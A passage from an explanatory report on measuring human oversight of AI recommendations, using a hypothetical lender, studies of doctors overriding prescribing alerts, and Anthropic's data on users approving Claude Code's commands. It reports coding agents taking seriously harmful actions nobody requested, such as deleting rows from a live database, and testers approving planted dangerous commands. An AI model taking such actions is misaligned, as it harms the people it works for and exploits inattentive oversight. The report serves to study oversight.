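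The ruling dismissed all the claims for benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients could continue with claims about how Cigna reviewed their cases. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked the court to let the patients file their argument for a class action by 29 October 2026, and the trial was due to start on 30 November 2027. A similar case was under way in Connecticut.

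Before ProPublica published its original story, the Maryland Insurance Administration told the outlet that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reported that state insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers raised concerns after publication.

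The US District Court for the Eastern District of California looked beyond the allegations to evidence on one question, whether PxDx had handled the claims of three of the patients. Cigna argued that it had not. One of its medical officers stated that every PxDx denial produced a separate letter to the patient and the healthcare provider, and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx, which would have weakened any inference from the missing letters, but they offered no evidence for this. The court therefore accepted that PxDx had not handled the three patients' claims, relying on the missing letters and on Cigna's word that PxDx denials always produced them.

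## What do override rates and review times reveal about quality?

The lender's log for the month gives an override rate of 4% and a mean review time of 40 seconds. Neither figure measures how many of the AI's errors the reviewers catch, so a low override rate isn't proof of rubber-stamping, nor is a long review time proof of care. Each figure can still rule out some possibilities.

### One equation, three unknowns

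Every override falls either on a wrong recommendation or on a correct one. Wrong recommendations make up a share of the total equal to the error rate, and reviewers override a share of those equal to the catch rate. Correct recommendations make up the rest, and reviewers override a share of those equal to the false override rate. Adding the two groups gives an identity that always holds:

**override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false override rate**

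The log supplies only the left-hand side of the equation. All three quantities on the right depend on which recommendations were wrong, which the log does not record. Even if the lender knew that the error rate was 5%, it would still have one equation with two unknowns.

Two hypothetical teams each review 10,000 recommendations, 500 of which are wrong. The first team reads carefully, overrides 400 of the wrong recommendations and leaves every correct one alone. The second team reads nothing and overrides 4% of the files at random, which on average means 20 of the wrong recommendations and 380 of the correct ones. Each team's log contains 400 overrides. The table adds two more cases.

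| Overrides that were right, out of 400 | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (the careful team) | 80% | 0% | 100 |
| 200 | 40% | 2.1% | 500 |
| 20 (the random team) | 4% | 4% | 860 |
| 0 | 0% | 4.2% | 900 |

The random team ends up with 360 more wrong decisions than the AI would have made alone. Its catch rate and false override rate are equal, as they will be on average for anyone who overrides without regard to the case. Reviewers show discernment only if they override a larger share of wrong recommendations than of correct ones, and the override rate can't show this because it counts both kinds of override together.

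### A ceiling on the catch rate

The identity does give one useful limit. The false override rate cannot be negative, so the first term on the right cannot exceed the override rate. Dividing by the error rate gives:

**catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate**

The lender's reviewers override 4% of recommendations, and 5% of recommendations are wrong, so the catch rate could be anything from 0 to 80% (4% ÷ 5%). If overrides fell to 1% while the error rate stayed at 5%, the maximum would drop to 20%, since 100 overrides cannot correct more than 100 of 500 errors.

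The ceiling is only as accurate as the error rate, which has to come from outside the log. Loan repayments help a little, but they can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. A better method is to have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the AI's recommendation.

If the staff rechecked a sample of 400 recommendations and found 20 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 8%. The reviewers could be catching at most half of the errors if the rate were 8%, but they could be catching all of them if it were 3%, because there would then be fewer errors than overrides.

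Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate as one sign of whether reviewers are still vigilant. Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate "is not reviewing". With no overrides, the ceiling on the catch rate is zero, provided there were errors to catch. A reviewer who has handled only 20 loans at a 5% error rate has a 36% chance of having met no errors, while R3, who handles about 2,000 a month, would meet about 100. Even for R3, "not reviewing" goes slightly too far, since R3 might study every file but be persuaded by the AI's output to drop every doubt, in which case the review would take place but have no benefit.

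The lender could also recheck only the overrides. Review reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right, so this would show whether the reviewers help even if the error rate is unknown. It wouldn't give the catch rate, because if 300 of the 400 overrides were right, they might have corrected most of the AI's errors or a tenth of them.

### Why no override rate is good in itself

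If the lender's override rate fell from 4% to 1%, at least three things could have happened:

- The AI improved. Its error rate fell to 1%, and the reviewers now correct every error.
- The reviewers stopped paying attention. They used to catch 400 of 500 errors and now catch 100.
- The reviewers became more discerning. They used to correct 100 errors and overturn 300 good recommendations, and now they only correct the 100 errors. Wrong decisions fell from 700 to 400.

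A manager who saw only the falling rate could reasonably praise the reviewers or retrain them.

A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one, because it can mean either that reviewers are catching a bad AI's errors or that they are overturning correct recommendations. Suppose reviewers override 30% of 10,000 recommendations, but only 5% of the recommendations are wrong. Then at least 2,500 of the 3,000 overrides were mistakes. An override rate well above the error rate proves that reviewers are overturning correct recommendations, which a rate below the error rate cannot prove.

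The lender also should not aim for an override rate equal to the error rate. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, reviewers who overrode 5% of files at random would hit that target but catch only about 5% of the errors. A target would also give reviewers a reason to override decisions just to meet it.

### What happened when researchers checked the overrides

Researchers have reviewed patients' records to judge whether doctors were justified in overriding alerts from prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn about the dose, an allergy or an interaction with another drug. The alert works like a recommendation to change the order, and the doctor can usually override it by keeping the order.

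Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of this kind. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that the researchers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The two did not move together. One of the 23, a study of outpatient care by Nanji and colleagues, found almost the same override rate for three types of alert, with very different results when the researchers judged the overrides:

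| Reason for the alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 77.4% | 92% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |

Two studies of single alert types show how researchers make these judgments. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 drug-interaction alerts over three years in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers then randomly picked eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate.

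*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. The reviewers who judged whether each override was appropriate agreed closely with each other. They did not know how often each prescriber overrode alerts, which reduced the risk of bias. According to Poly and colleagues, the prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts, and only 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate.

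An override can be appropriate even when the alert is correct. For example, a doctor who kept the prescription but promised to monitor the patient, as the alert advised, could count as acting appropriately. Wrongly overriding an alert can also do much more harm than wrongly following one. Some of the inappropriate overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* exposed patients to a higher risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure, whereas changing a safe prescription may do little harm. All five studies in the review that looked at harm from drugs reported more of it after inappropriate overrides.

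Most of this research examines only the alerts doctors overrode, so it cannot show how they handled the ones they accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) covers both. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records for 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital and judged only 28 of the alerts clinically relevant. Doctors had rightly overridden 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts and wrongly overridden 15 of the 28 relevant ones.

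These counts give every term of the identity. If we treat an irrelevant alert as a wrong recommendation, the error rate was 92.7%, the catch rate 96% and the false override rate 54%, which together give the override rate of 92.9%. Someone who knew only the override rate and the error rate could have worked out that the catch rate was at least 92%, but the false override rate could have been anywhere from 4% to 100%. The false override rate matters more to patients because it measures how often doctors override the few relevant alerts.

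The study also casts doubt on the override count. The hospital's log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden because the doctor had withdrawn the order. The reviewers found that many doctors had placed the same order again within 48 hours, and counted these cases as overrides. At least 155 of the 182 labels were therefore misleading. Similarly, if R3 at the lender accepted a refusal, then told the applicant to resubmit the form and approved the second application, the log would show two acceptances and no override.

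Park and colleagues chose 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode, and picked cases partly by how the log had labelled them, so their 92.9% is not the rate for the whole department. Deciding what counts as an error is also hard, even with the patient's full record. The three reviewers agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant, and less on whether the doctor had responded well.

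### How far to trust a logged review time

The lender's mean review time of 40 seconds was too short for reviewers to have read every file in full on the logged screen. A long mean would prove much less, because the timer keeps running if R3 leaves the desk.

Files left open while reviewers are away can greatly inflate the average review time. At an average of 40 seconds each, the month's 10,000 reviews total 400,000 seconds. If each of the five reviewers left one file open during an hour-long lunch on each of 20 working days, those 100 files would account for 360,000 seconds. The other 9,900 would have averaged about four seconds each.

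One careless reviewer among careful ones can also go unnoticed in an average. If the reviewers handle equal numbers of cases, four of them could average 48 seconds while R3 averages eight, and the overall mean would still be 40. R3 would then be spending an average of eight seconds on each of 2,000 applicants a month. The lender would learn more from the share of reviews below some plausible minimum, broken down by reviewer and time of day. Some short reviews would still be harmless, because an application with no income listed may need only a glance.

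One way to keep lunch breaks out of review times is to stop the clock when a user is inactive. Health researchers have tried this with the logs of electronic health records, which track what each clinician opens and edits. Rule, Melnick and Apathy reviewed 102 articles that used such logs in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (2022) and found little agreement on what counts as inactivity. One major supplier, Epic, counts a user as active only while clicks or keystrokes come less than five seconds apart. Another, Cerner, allows 45 seconds between actions, or counts a minute as active if it contains enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers who built their own measures used limits from 30 seconds to five minutes.

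The choice of inactivity limit could determine how much review time is counted. If R3 opened a file, read bank statements for 38 seconds without touching the mouse and then clicked "accept", almost none of that time would count under a five-second limit. Under a five-minute limit all of it would count, but so would 38 seconds away from the desk. Rule and colleagues likewise note that a three-minute gap in the log may mean that a clinician was reading a note or had walked away. Seventeen of the articles in their review warned that current measures may underestimate use, for example by missing silent reading, and six warned of overestimates.

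Only eight of the 102 articles reported checking their measures against another source. Several relied on clinicians' own accounts of their hours, and only one compared logged times with screen recordings. Cerner had reportedly compared its measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians but had not published the results.

Direct comparisons suggest that log timings are more accurate on average than for single cases. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared audit log times with those recorded by observers during 101 clinic visits. The mean difference was −0.2, apparently in minutes, for physicians logging in (standard deviation 1.5) and 0.3 for logging off (standard deviation 1.9). Errors of that size largely cancel out over many visits, but in a single 40-second review the error could exceed the length of the review. The lender's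 software should do better, since it times the opening and the decision directly instead of inferring them from other events. Even perfect login and logoff times would not show what the physician did in between.

Other researchers are more confident in logs. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours*, a study of pediatricians, calls access logs valid for assessing what clinicians do in the record because they agree with direct observation and with physicians' own reports of work outside hours. That agreement is a reasonable basis for using logs to measure workload, but to judge whether R3 properly reviewed one applicant, the lender would need the log to be accurate about that case.

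Interruptions make review times harder to interpret. For *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026) had an observer follow 20 emergency physicians for one shift each, about 150 hours in total. The physicians spent a median of 34% of the shift at a computer and 27% with patients, and switched frequently between these and other tasks, such as phone calls and talking to colleagues. If a patient's record stayed open during these switches, the time logged would include many minutes when nobody was reading it. The researchers used logs only for work after the shift, where they treated any gap of more than 59 seconds as inactivity, so they did not compare the logs with the observer's record of the same hours.

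### When users approve nearly everything

AI coding agents have produced much more approval data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which is an override rate of 3% in the terms used for the lender.

Users may trust the agent for good reasons and save their attention for when it matters. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) supports this interpretation. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift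 from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic found that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they look quite demanding when they review a plan instead of a single command. This fits the idea that people focus on the decisions where their judgment is most useful, although someone may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

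Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to check.

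The other reading is that users have stopped checking the commands. The approval rate can't show whether they have, because dangerous commands are presumably rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users reject 290 harmless commands in every 10,000 for reasons of their own. The approval rate would be 97.0% if they caught all ten dangerous commands and 97.1% if they caught none. An override rate of 3% would limit the share of dangerous commands users could have caught only if more than 3% of commands were dangerous. As the AI becomes more reliable and dangerous commands become rarer, the override rate reveals less about how well users are checking.

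Anthropic had to plant errors to find out how often people catch them. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval becoming a habit. Anthropic's "auto mode", an automated classifier it was introducing, blocked 89% of the same commands.

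This is strong evidence for inattention, at least in that setting. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, though not what it measured, and they were not working on their own projects. People might look harder if their own database were at risk. But by Anthropic's count, 62% of ordinary users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that users still see.

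Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The comparison was also not a controlled trial, so users in the two groups may have given the agent different work.

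Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have run in auto mode unless the user chose otherwise. In this mode, a classifier lets safe commands through, and the agent asks the user mainly when it cannot find a safer route. Users will see fewer approval requests, and a larger share of those requests will probably be risky. Their approval rate could therefore fall sharply even if no one has become more careful.

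## Can richer logging close the gap?

The lender's log doesn't record what R3 saw, what R3 thought before the AI's recommendation appeared, or why R3 agreed with it. Several recent proposals would add such facts. Some additions would let an auditor draw new conclusions about the review, while others would mostly produce more records of the kind the lender already has.

Existing security guidance calls for little more than the lender's sample entry contains. An AI standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a rule on logging security-critical actions. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the rule covers the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome, all of which are already in the entry for application A-20931.

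### Recording who was in charge

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Its reason is that many serious failures come from breakdowns between the person and the system, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercises, and a log of inputs and outputs misses these. The paper proposes a minimum schema, or set of fields, with six kinds of record. The lender might fill them in like this:

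| Field | What the lender might record | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The case passed from the AI to R3, who may approve up to €10,000 against its advice | Whether R3 felt free to use that authority |
| Declared versus observed system role | The AI officially advises, but reviewers follow it in 96% of cases | Whether they follow it because it is right |
| Oversight checkpoints | R3 had to open the bank statements before deciding | Whether R3 read them |
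| Repair episodes | R3 saw that the AI had misread a winter gap in employment, and corrected it | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Grounding signals (here, signs that R3 and the AI had the same facts) | R3 confirmed the job history that the AI had used | Whether R3 checked it before confirming |
| Final decision ownership | R3 was responsible for the refusal, not R3's manager | Whether R3 decided well |

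The authority field improves on bare action logs by supplying a fact that *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* found missing from them. The repair episodes are also useful because each describes an error that somebody found. But like overrides, they don't show how many errors reviewers missed.

The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring workflow and a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. An invented workflow can show how the fields fit together, but not whether they would reveal poor reviewing in a real office. In *Moffatt*, Jake Moffatt relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from a chatbot on Air Canada's website after his grandmother died. Out-Law News reported that a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step, because earlier law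 had dealt with people's liability for pre-programmed tools.

The case is a good argument for recording a chatbot's role and who is responsible for its statements. It's a weaker argument for the oversight fields, because the dispute was about what the chatbot told a customer, not how well an employee had checked it. The claim that Article 12 requires such fields is only one interpretation.

### Recording what the reviewer saw

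A fuller log could record what R3 had on screen, including which documents appeared, in which version, and any confidence score from the AI.

Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, asked whether an organisation could show six months later what a clinician saw when overriding an AI. The post is a personal opinion on Futurium, a discussion platform run by the European Commission, and Phiri has since developed a framework for keeping such records. Royce Priem replied that what the clinician saw exists only at the moment of decision, so no later documentation can recover it. Priem's claim is slightly too strong for the lender, which could probably rebuild R3's screen if it kept every document and every version of its software, unless the credit bureau had since changed its data. Recording the screen at the time would be simpler and more convincing.

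This record is most useful for ruling things out. In the seasonal hotel worker's case, the AI treated a winter gap as a job loss. If the bank statements never appeared on screen, R3 could not have caught the error there, so retraining R3 would not help. If they did appear, R3 had a chance to catch it.

The lender could also use the record to decide what to fix. If it found 40 errors and the decisive document had been on screen in only ten of those cases, it should redesign the screen before blaming its reviewers.

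### Asking for a judgement first

R3's own decision, recorded before the AI's recommendation appears, is probably the most informative field the lender could add. Radiology already has a similar arrangement, in which AI acts as a "second reader" and its results appear only after the radiologist has read the scan. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from a European radiology society, distinguishes this from using AI as a "concurrent reader", whose results the radiologist can see throughout.

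At the lender, R3 would decide first. The software would then lock that decision and reveal the AI's recommendation, and R3 would keep or change the decision. Suppose the reviewers' first decisions differ from the AI's recommendation in 1,200 of a month's 10,000 cases. They keep their own decision in 400 of these, which become the month's overrides, and switch to the AI's in the other 800.

If reviewers recorded a first judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, agreement between the two would be much better evidence that they had examined the files, because they could not have copied the recommendation. If the AI recommends approval for 60% of applicants, and a reviewer who reads nothing also approves 60% at random, the two will agree on about 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Agreement on 88% would show that the first judgements drew on something in the files, though possibly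 only a single figure, such as income.

The log would also show how often the AI changes reviewers' minds. The present log counts those 800 cases among its 9,600 acceptances without marking them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions to make the system credible before introducing wrong ones. A loan AI that is right 95% of the time builds the same trust. A record of first judgements would show whether reviewers abandon their own view for the AI's more often as the months pass.

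But the reviewers may have been right to give way in most of the 800 cases. When R3 and the AI disagree over a plain approval or refusal, exactly one of them is wrong. The AI is wrong on only 500 files, so the reviewers must have been wrong in at least 700 of the 1,200 disagreements.

Experienced staff could recheck those 800 cases. If they found that the AI was wrong in 300 of them, the reviewers had correctly disagreed with it 300 times and then backed down. They would need more confidence or authority, rather than more training in reading files. If R3 and the AI made the same mistake, the log would show only that they agreed.

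The field is misleading if reviewers can tell what the AI recommended before they open its recommendation. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists could see in their worklist whether the AI had classed an examination as normal, and that some used this to choose which software to read the examination in. A note that they had judged the scan before opening the AI's results would have been accurate but misleading. The lender would have to make sure, for example, that its queue did not list likely refusals separately.

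A separate first judgement also takes time. The thoracic imaging guide cites several studies in which radiologists read faster and performed only minimally worse when the AI's results were visible throughout. The benefit of judging first may be small in some work, although those studies often compared just one task. Even if the benefit is small, the lender would learn more about its reviewers from the log.

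### Requiring written reasons

Airia, which sells AI governance software, claims its approval workflows log "oversight quality". The fields it lists are the reviewer's identity, the time, the context, the reason for an override and the escalation path. A reason for an override may help an auditor judge it, but any errors the lender's reviewers missed are among the 9,600 acceptances. Asking for reasons only when reviewers disagree also gives them a small incentive to agree.

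The lender could require a reason for every decision. If each took 30 seconds to write, the acceptances alone would add 80 hours a month, or 16 hours per reviewer, to the 111 hours the team now logs. Busy reviewers would soon paste in "income too low for the amount requested". Software can find repeated phrases, but it cannot easily tell which ones are careless, because many applicants do have too little income.

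Language models make the problem harder. A detailed reason used to be fairly good evidence that its writer had read the file, because inventing one took nearly as much work. Now R3 could give the file to a chatbot and get a different, specific and plausible reason for each applicant in seconds. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) proposes a common record of how people and AI agents divide their work. It recommends adding evidence from employees, partly because formal data can miss unofficial AI use. The lender might learn more about who writes the reasons from a confidential survey than from the log.

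Written reasons still have some value because an auditor can check their claims. If R3 wrote "no income in summer" and the bank statements show hotel wages every July, R3 either did not read the statements or misread them. A correct reason proves less, since a chatbot could have supplied it. Mototsugu Shiraki, replying to Phiri on Futurium, warned that people can rewrite a rationale afterwards to match the outcome. The lender could prevent this by locking the text when R3 decides, and could learn more by asking for the reason before the recommendation appears.

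Logging how confident R3 feels would probably add little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants were often highly confident after missing a defect that gave no visible sign. Seeing their results from the previous round did not correct their confidence.

### Making the log tamper-evident

These fields lose their value if someone at the lender can edit them later undetected. One protection is to chain the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a record, and changing even one character of the record changes the code. Each entry in a chained log includes the hash of the entry before it. If a manager altered the entry of 14 October, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

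The manager could try to hide this by recalculating every later hash. A digital signature on each entry prevents that, because a valid signature requires a secret key. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by the developer of a signing tool, recommends keeping the key and the signed records where the AI agent can't access them. For a record of human review, the lender should also keep the key away from the reviewers and their managers.

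Detecting deleted entries requires a separate safeguard. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a Futurium post giving the opinion of another tool's developer, recommends numbering the entries and marking the last one. If entries 0 and 2 exist, the checking software reports that entry 1 is missing. The developer also wants a separately written checker that shares no code with the logging tool, so that an outsider doesn't have to trust the organisation that kept the log. That would be useful in a dispute over the lender's own conduct.

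IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft specification, proposes a common format for records of conversations with AI agents, to help operators detect where an agent departed from what they intended. It focuses on the agent's behaviour rather than the attention of the person supervising it.

None of these protections adds a missing fact or corrects a false one. If a colleague was using R3's account, the log preserves the wrong name. *Traccia* (2026) describes a governance platform that hashes inputs and outputs, and claims to guarantee that the stored evidence faithfully represents the original interaction. Hashes can show only that the record has not changed since the software hashed it. The platform also records approvals, reviewers' identities and comments, which the paper presents as implementing Article 14's oversight requirement. Those fields link a decision to a person but do not show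 how well that person carried out the review.

Signing is more useful when combined with other fields. If an independent service signed and timestamped R3's first judgement before the software released the recommendation, the lender could prove the order of the two events to someone who did not trust the lender's clocks.

### Logging attention itself

The most ambitious approach would be to record where R3 looks. Clicks and scrolling show which parts of a file R3 brought onto the screen, while an eye tracker estimates, many times a second, which point on the screen R3 is looking at. The tracker could show that R3's eyes had passed over every line of the bank statements, but people can look straight at something and not notice it.

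*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) showed that people can look directly at something without noticing it. In the study, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last set of scans also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. So at least 11 radiologists looked at the gorilla and missed it, compared with four who noticed it.

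Nobody had asked the radiologists to look for gorillas, whereas R3's job is to look for the AI's mistakes. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers on medical staff missing things in plain sight. They describe other studies in which the missed object was medically important:

- Radiologists searched chest scans for nodules, and 33 of 50 failed to report a large breast mass in the final scan.
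- Nursing students monitored a simulated patient who was losing blood. Of 40 students, 26 failed to deal with the problem although they had looked at the relevant part of the simulation for at least a fifth of a second.

Hults and colleagues conclude that fixation (where the eyes rest) is "a poor proxy for noticing". They also caution that most of these studies do not establish why people missed things. Participants may, for example, have been dividing their attention between several tasks, rather than failing to notice something because it was unexpected. The cause makes little difference to someone interpreting an eye-tracking log, because the log records a fixation either way.

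The same thing happens with text, which is closer to loan files. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each. One report contained a sentence that did not belong there. 75% of the physicians pointed it out when it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, but only 22% did when it was a normal eye examination in a passage about bones. Some may have noticed the eye examination but not mentioned it, since the task was to describe abnormalities. Still, an AI's error in a loan file is likely to resemble the eye examination, because it will look like ordinary loan data.

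A clear duty to watch for danger does not solve the problem either. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments in which drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the object. The researchers concluded that drivers had to see the obstacle and also understand that they needed to act.

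*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), a study of how people miss AI edits to images, explains these failures using two stages. Features of the image first guide a viewer's attention to a place, and the viewer then has to recognise what is there, which is a separate step. An eye tracker provides evidence mainly about the first stage.

Tracking could also penalise good reviewers. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. The researchers interpret this as a sign of expertise, because the analysts filter out details irrelevant to the match. An experienced loan reviewer may likewise go straight to three important figures, and a rule that rewarded looking at every page would rate that person below a beginner who did so.

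Gaze records, like review times, are better for showing that a review was not careful than for showing that it was. If R3 never looked at the bank statements, R3 did not read them on that screen. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, in which the backup driver was watching television on a phone.

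Behaviour may also provide some information about groups of reviews. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who detected a defect tended to take longer and pause more often without typing. A timer that stops when the user is inactive might therefore discard some of the best evidence of thought. The study's physiological measures varied too much from person to person to serve as general indicators of oversight.

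The same study suggests that the order of cases matters. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but the lender could look for the same pattern without an eye tracker because its log already contains the order of cases.

### The costs of watching reviewers

More detailed logging puts the reviewers under surveillance. EU data-protection law requires employers to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data and to collect only what is necessary for it. Employers usually cannot rely on consent, because staff may not feel free to refuse. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance.

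The AI Act could also apply, because it treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. If the lender used AI to score R3's attention, it might need a second person to oversee that system.

Even recording the overseer's name can be difficult. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing what AI applications do. The company's logs record the customer organisation but not the individual user. Identifying the overseer would require the company to change its login and logging systems, and could conflict with data privacy.

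Richer logs would be easy to store but harder to interpret. An eye tracker taking 60 readings a second would produce 24 million readings during the lender's 400,000 seconds of monthly review, or 2,400 for each of the 10,000 decisions. Screen recordings would also duplicate applicants' bank statements, and the lender would have to secure those copies and eventually delete them.

Monitoring could also make the job worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgment, such as concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops did not test surveillance, but if the lender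 used logs to require equal attention to every page, it would push R3 towards checking everything, the method these participants disliked. Faas and colleagues argue that overseers need motivation to do the job well, so a lender that tries too hard to document its oversight could weaken it.

### Which additions are worth making

The lender would learn most from asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the recommendation. To save time, it could hide the recommendation in only a random tenth of cases, about 1,000 a month. R3 would know which cases these were and might read them more carefully, so the results could make the reviewers look better than they are. Records of what was on screen and what R3 had authority to do are also worth keeping, because they can show that R3 had no real chance to correct an error, and collecting them doesn't involve monitoring R3's body.

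Signatures make the facts already in a log more credible, but they add no new facts about the review. Written reasons are useful for overrides and perhaps for a sample of acceptances, but thousands of reasons for routine acceptances would mostly make the log longer. Continuous eye tracking would do the same, except where it showed that R3 had not looked at all.

Even with all these fields, the lender would not know which 500 recommendations were wrong. It would still have to recheck cases or add recommendations it already knows are wrong (seeded errors) to the reviewers' queue.

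## How do evidence-scoring tools work, and what does a high score mean?

Once the lender has decided which fields to log, it can use software to check whether the records contain them. Evidence-scoring tools assess how well an organisation's records support a governance or legal claim, and usually give the result as a percentage, a level or a list of gaps. One of them, the Decision Evidence Maturity Model (DEMM), has a published formula and open-source code, so anyone can work out by hand what its score measures. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) presents DEMM as a method for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as databases and command lines, but DEMM's questions also suit the lender's loan reviews.

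### The container fallacy

DEMM is a response to what Solozobov calls the container fallacy, the assumption that an organisation with a log, ledger or signed record can answer an auditor's questions from it. Suppose a company puts a firewall between an AI agent and its tools, and the firewall logs every command it allows or blocks. If it allows a command that wipes a database, the log shows only that the command got through, not what happened to the database. People may still assume that the log covers the loss. Solozobov surveyed seven kinds of record and found that each left out something closely related to what it recorded well, which makes the gap easy to overlook.

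Each DEMM rating combines a question that an outsider is entitled to ask, a property of the decision, and the surviving records, so DEMM does not rate a log as sufficient in general.

### Eight properties and six stages

DEMM divides a decision into eight properties. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), a later paper that tests the approach, defines each property by the questions it answers. The table applies the properties to the lender and gives the matching row in the software for each. The software merges the first two properties, so it scores seven rows.

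| Property | Question about application A-20931 | Row in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Actor identity | Who made the decision? | Actor identity and authority |
| Principal authority | On whose behalf, and who authorised them? | Actor identity and authority |
| Action boundary | What could R3 do, and what did R3 do? | Action boundary and configuration |
| Policy basis | Which lending rules applied? | Policy basis |
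| Decision basis | What evidence or reasoning supported the refusal? | Reasoning trace |
| Data and resource touch | Which data did the decision use or change? | Inputs |
| Lifecycle context | Which version of the AI was running? | State after the decision |
| Verification strength | Is the record signed or replayable, or is it only someone's account? | Output action |

Some of these pairings are loose. For example, the software's last row covers what action someone took, not how well protected the record of that action is.

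An adapter first translates the records into a common format. The software then works through six stages:

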